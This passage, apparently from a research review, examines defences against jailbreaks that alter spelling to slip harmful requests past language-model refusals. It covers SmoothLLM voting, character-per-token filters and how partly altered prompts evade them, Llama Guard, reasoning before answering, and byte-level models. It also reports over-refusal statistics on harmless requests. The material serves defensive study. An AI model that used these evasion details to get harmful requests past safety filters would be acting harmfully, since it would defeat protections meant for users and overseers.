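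Some evidence suggests that they do. Li and colleagues used ten copies and changed 10 per cent of the characters, which gives a ten-letter word a 65 per cent chance of at least one change. On 50 harmful requests, the vote led to refusal 88 per cent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B but only 50 per cent of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen had refused 79 of 100 normally spelled requests in the earlier behaviour check.

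On Qwen, the logit gap averaged 8.9 for the copies that the model refused and −0.5 for those it answered. Li and colleagues argue that this difference must come from the tokens, because all the copies mean the same thing. However, random letters can change or destroy a word's meaning, and sorting the copies by whether the model refused them would produce a difference in the average gap whatever the cause.

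The team then scored SmoothLLM on 200 HarmBench requests, but the result depends heavily on which requests are in the denominator, because the team ran the vote only on requests that the model had refused before SmoothLLM made any copies.

| Model | Attack success without SmoothLLM (%) | Not refused at first | Harmful after the vote | Success among requests voted on (%) | Success among all 200 (%) |
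|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | 20 | 10 | 5.6 | 15.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0 | 96 | 21 | 20.2 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0 | 57 | 24 | 16.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5 | 21 | 8 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0 | 32 | 9 | 5.4 | 20.5 |

Mistral refused 104 of the 200 requests at first, and 21 of those (20.2 per cent) led to harmful answers after the vote. The last column also counts the other 96 requests as failures, so the rate becomes (96 + 21) / 200, or 58.5 per cent. By that measure, SmoothLLM seems to make Mistral much less safe, since the original rate was 35 per cent.

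That comparison is misleading, because the 35 per cent includes only answers that a judge model rated at least partly harmful, while the 96 include every answer that was not a refusal. Many of the 96 were probably harmless. If all of them were, Mistral's rate would be 21 out of 200, or 10.5 per cent, so the true rate is between 10.5 and 58.5 per cent. The same calculation gives a range of 5 to 15 per cent for Llama, well below its original 37 per cent. For the other four models, the range includes the original rate, so it is unclear whether SmoothLLM helped.

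Over-refusal fell on four of the five models, for instance from 11.2 to 7.2 per cent on Mistral, but rose from 7.2 to 9.6 per cent on Llama. Li and colleagues think it fell because the vote overrules occasional mistaken refusals. Random errors could also explain the falls if they weaken refusal of both harmless and harmful requests.

### Counting characters per token

A filter can also treat a low number of characters per token as a warning sign, because altered text splits into more tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a 613-character passage from a famous speech, which GPT-4o's tokeniser splits into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. When every letter was shifted three places along the alphabet, the passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

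They tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts, each in its original form and in five encodings: binary, Base64, shifted letters, reversed text and leetspeak. For each of four tokenisers, they chose the threshold that best separated the original prompts from the encoded ones. The thresholds ranged from 2.69 to 2.92 characters per token, and accuracy was above 99 per cent for every encoding. The filter adds almost no computation, because the service has to tokenise the text anyway. A more common filter, which measures how badly a small language model predicts the text, did not separate the two groups clearly.

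That accuracy applies to prompts altered from beginning to end. Even their leetspeak replaced nine letters, including most of the vowels, wherever they occurred. But an attack on refusal may need to alter only a few words. Suppose "gard3n" takes four tokens in "Water the gard3n daily" and the other words take one each. The sentence has 22 characters in seven tokens, an average of 3.1 characters per token, which is above all four thresholds.

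Zychlinski and Kainan suggest catching partly altered prompts by averaging the characters per token over a short window that slides along the text. Their example uses a window of five tokens. The five tokens from " gar" to " daily" average 2.6 characters, so such a window would catch the altered word. But short windows would probably also cause many false alarms, since the harmless phrase "If I go to a" averages only 2.4 characters if each word is one token. Zychlinski and Kainan give no accuracy figures for partly altered prompts.

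Program code, part numbers, chemical formulas and unfamiliar names are also likely to trigger the filter because they often split into short tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test these as separate categories. They did test Chinese and Arabic, where the difference between ordinary and encoded text shrank sharply. To deal with this, they add GPT-2's tokeniser, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. Decoding those tokens one at a time gives more characters than the original text contains, so the filter can recognise such text and treat it separately. The study did not cover altered text in those languages.

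The filter's success confirms the first step of the proposed mechanism, that heavy alteration fragments text. It provides no evidence about refusal, because the filter does not test for harmful content and would block a garbled question about gardening as readily as a garbled harmful request.

### Separate safety classifiers

A guard model, by contrast, is trained to detect harmful text. Li and colleagues placed Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, in front of two chat models and returned a fixed refusal whenever it flagged a request. On Llama, they compared this guard with Self-Reminder, a system prompt that reminds the model to behave responsibly.

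| Model and defence | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 37.0 | 7.2 |
| with Self-Reminder | 11.0 | 25.6 |
| with Llama Guard 3 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B alone | 35.0 | 11.2 |
| with Llama Guard 3 | 7.0 | 12.0 |

The Llama Guard 3 classifier reduced attack success by 27 or 28 percentage points and raised over-refusal by only 0.8 points on each model. None of the team's retrained models did as well on both measures. The result for the Llama model also held under three judge models. Attack success ranged from 34 to 48 per cent without the classifier and from 8 to 16 per cent with it.

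The classifier flagged about 95 per cent of the 40,530 inputs it received in these tests. If each altered version of a request had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past it, nearly every request would get through at least once in 200 attempts. Attack success was only 7 to 10 per cent, so either the misses were concentrated on a few requests or the chat model refused or misunderstood most of what got through.

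Llama Guard has the same tokeniser as Llama 3, so the classifier and the Llama chat model receive the same fragments. The classifier usually detects the harm when the chat model does not refuse, so the fragments must still contain enough information to recognise most of these requests. This supports the premise that models can understand altered spelling, and it counts against the stronger claim that the tokeniser prevents training from fixing the problem.

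The over-refusal test used normal spelling, so it does not show whether Llama Guard 3 recognised the harmful content or just flagged most text with odd spelling. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a training method that guards against the second possibility by applying the same changes of spacing, capitals and lookalike letters to harmful and harmless examples. Li and colleagues altered only harmful requests when they retrained their chat models.

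Classifiers also have tokenisers and can share the weakness. The type of tokeniser seems to change the size of the weakness but not remove it. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, character noise caused extra disturbance with every type tested, most with SentencePiece and least with byte-level BPE. Test results can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. For *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, five of the eight alterations in the test had also appeared in training, and the tests did not include attackers who adapt to the classifier.

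That system is designed to check the model's answer as well as the user's request. Checking the answer could avoid much of the problem, because chat models usually reply in normal spelling even when the question is garbled. A harmful answer would then be in the kind of text the classifier was mainly trained on.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes "garden" while working out what "gard3n" means, the usual token for the word enters its context, and every later position can use it. The model thus recovers in writing a word that its early layers sometimes fail to recover internally. Reasoning first also gives the model a chance to identify the request before it writes the first word of the answer, where refusal is usually decided.

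Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen-3-4B, which can run with or without reasoning. On 200 altered requests, attack success fell from 5.5 per cent without reasoning to 1.5 per cent with it. In one case, the model without reasoning treated the misspelled name of a toxic chemical as a typing error and discussed the compound. With reasoning, it corrected the spelling, noted the danger and refused. In another case, the model without reasoning responded that the request was unclear, but with reasoning it deciphered the request and refused. The team examined 154 reasoning texts and found explicit discussion of safety in 99 per cent of the refusals.

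The fall from 5.5 to 1.5 per cent is a change from 11 requests to 3, so chance could account for some of it. The experiment also doesn't show that spelling out the word helped. Reasoning might make the model more careful about any harmful request, including those with normal spelling. To separate these effects, researchers could edit the reasoning so that it discusses the request without writing the safety word correctly. If the model then refused less often, the correct spelling would be the likely cause of the original improvement.

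For two models without built-in reasoning, the team added an instruction to analyse each request before responding. On 50 altered requests, Mistral's refusals rose from 36 to 62 per cent, while Llama's fell from 70 to 64 per cent. Llama's drop is only three requests, which is well within chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. Mistral's gain is large enough to be convincing, but some of it may be a general increase in caution, since all 50 requests were harmful.

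### Models that read bytes

The most direct way to prevent fragmentation is to build a model without a fixed subword vocabulary. A byte-level model receives "garden" and "gard3n" as six bytes each, with only one byte different. Processing every byte separately is slow, so recent designs group bytes into patches of varying length and run the main network on the patches. These models still divide the text, but they learn where to place the boundaries and do not look up each piece in a fixed list.

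Byte-level models remain uncommon. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues wrote in *Bolmo* (December 2025) that all leading language models still used subword tokens. They made their own byte-level models, also called Bolmo, by converting existing token-based models, which took less than 1 per cent of a typical pretraining budget. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.1 per cent on tests of character understanding, compared with 56.0 for Olmo 3, the model it came from. Some of that gain probably comes from extra training data about spelling.

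Bolmo also keeps part of the old vocabulary. It adds the vector of the longest old token ending at each byte to that byte's own vector. With the toy vocabulary from earlier, the last letter of "garden" would receive the vector for the whole word, but the last letter of "gard3n" would receive only the vector for "n". A misspelling would still remove the whole word's vector from the input.

In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), Hwang, Wang and Gu compared byte-level and token-based models that they had trained on the same clean text with the same amount of computation. They altered the questions in HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a passage. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The table shows accuracy for the larger models.

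| Text | Token-based | Byte-level (H-Net) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| All capitals | 43.0 | 61.7 |
| Random capitals | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| Deleted characters | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Repeated characters | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| Spaces between letters | 31.6 | 31.1 |

Reading bytes helped greatly with capitals and a little with deleted or repeated characters. It did not help with spaces between letters, where both models were only slightly better than guessing.

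One reason may be that byte-level models learn to place boundaries at spaces. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) reports this pattern in byte-level versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-4B. When every letter has a space after it, these models cut the text into single characters, much as a tokeniser would. Penalising boundaries at spaces made the Llama version less sensitive to noise but reduced its accuracy on normal text from 72.9 to 58.5 per cent. Overall, neither converted model was more robust than its token-based original.

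The same researchers then trained the token-based and byte-level Llama models on altered HellaSwag questions. On text with spaces between letters, the byte-level model improved from 48.8 to 56.1 per cent, while the token-based model stayed at 46.6. They call this a "hard bottleneck" of a fixed vocabulary. On the other alterations, the token-based model often improved just as much. Its accuracy rose from 52.0 to 59.3 per cent with deleted characters and from 49.1 to 58.6 with repeated characters. After training, the two models kept almost the same share of their above-chance accuracy on altered text, 68.7 per cent for tokens and 69.9 for bytes. Suitable training data therefore made up for most of the disadvantage of tokens on this task, except on text with spaces between letters.

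Other comparisons favour bytes more clearly. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that two byte-level designs outperformed a token-based Llama 3.2 on the same five kinds of alteration. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a byte-level coding model with 7 billion parameters solved fewer unaltered problems than a token-based one (26.2 against 32.9 per cent) but more altered ones (18.7 against 14.9). Most of that advantage came from changes to spacing and indentation, so the result is weaker evidence about misspelled words.

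Tao and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how much of the damage comes from fragmentation. They trained one character-level model and three subword models in the same way to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. With 10 per cent character noise, the character-level model lost 30 per cent of its normal performance, even though its tokens could not fragment, and the subword models lost an average of 47 per cent. All four lost 10 to 15 per cent when the noise affected whole words. If the models are otherwise comparable, fragmentation accounts for about a third of the subword models' loss from character noise, and the wrong letters themselves account for the rest.

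All these experiments measured ordinary tasks. Researchers do not seem to have published a direct test of whether byte-level models still refuse harmful requests when the spelling changes. Better comprehension would not guarantee refusal. A byte-level model whose safety data contained only correct spellings would not have learned to refuse requests containing the bytes of an altered word, and if it understood the word more easily, its harmful answers might be more useful.

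Bolmo, a byte-level model, may let researchers run the test with little computation. Minixhofer and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from those of an Olmo 3 version trained to follow instructions, then added the difference to Bolmo's weights. Without further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1 to 67.4 per cent, close to the Olmo 3 version's 66.9 per cent. If safety training transfers in the same way, researchers could send identical altered requests to a token-based model and a byte-level model with the same safety training. They would also need to measure how well each model understood the requests. If the byte-level model kept more of its refusals at the same level of understanding, that would be good evidence that fragmentation is part of the cause. If both models lost refusals equally, the gap in the safety data would be a better explanation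 than the tokeniser.
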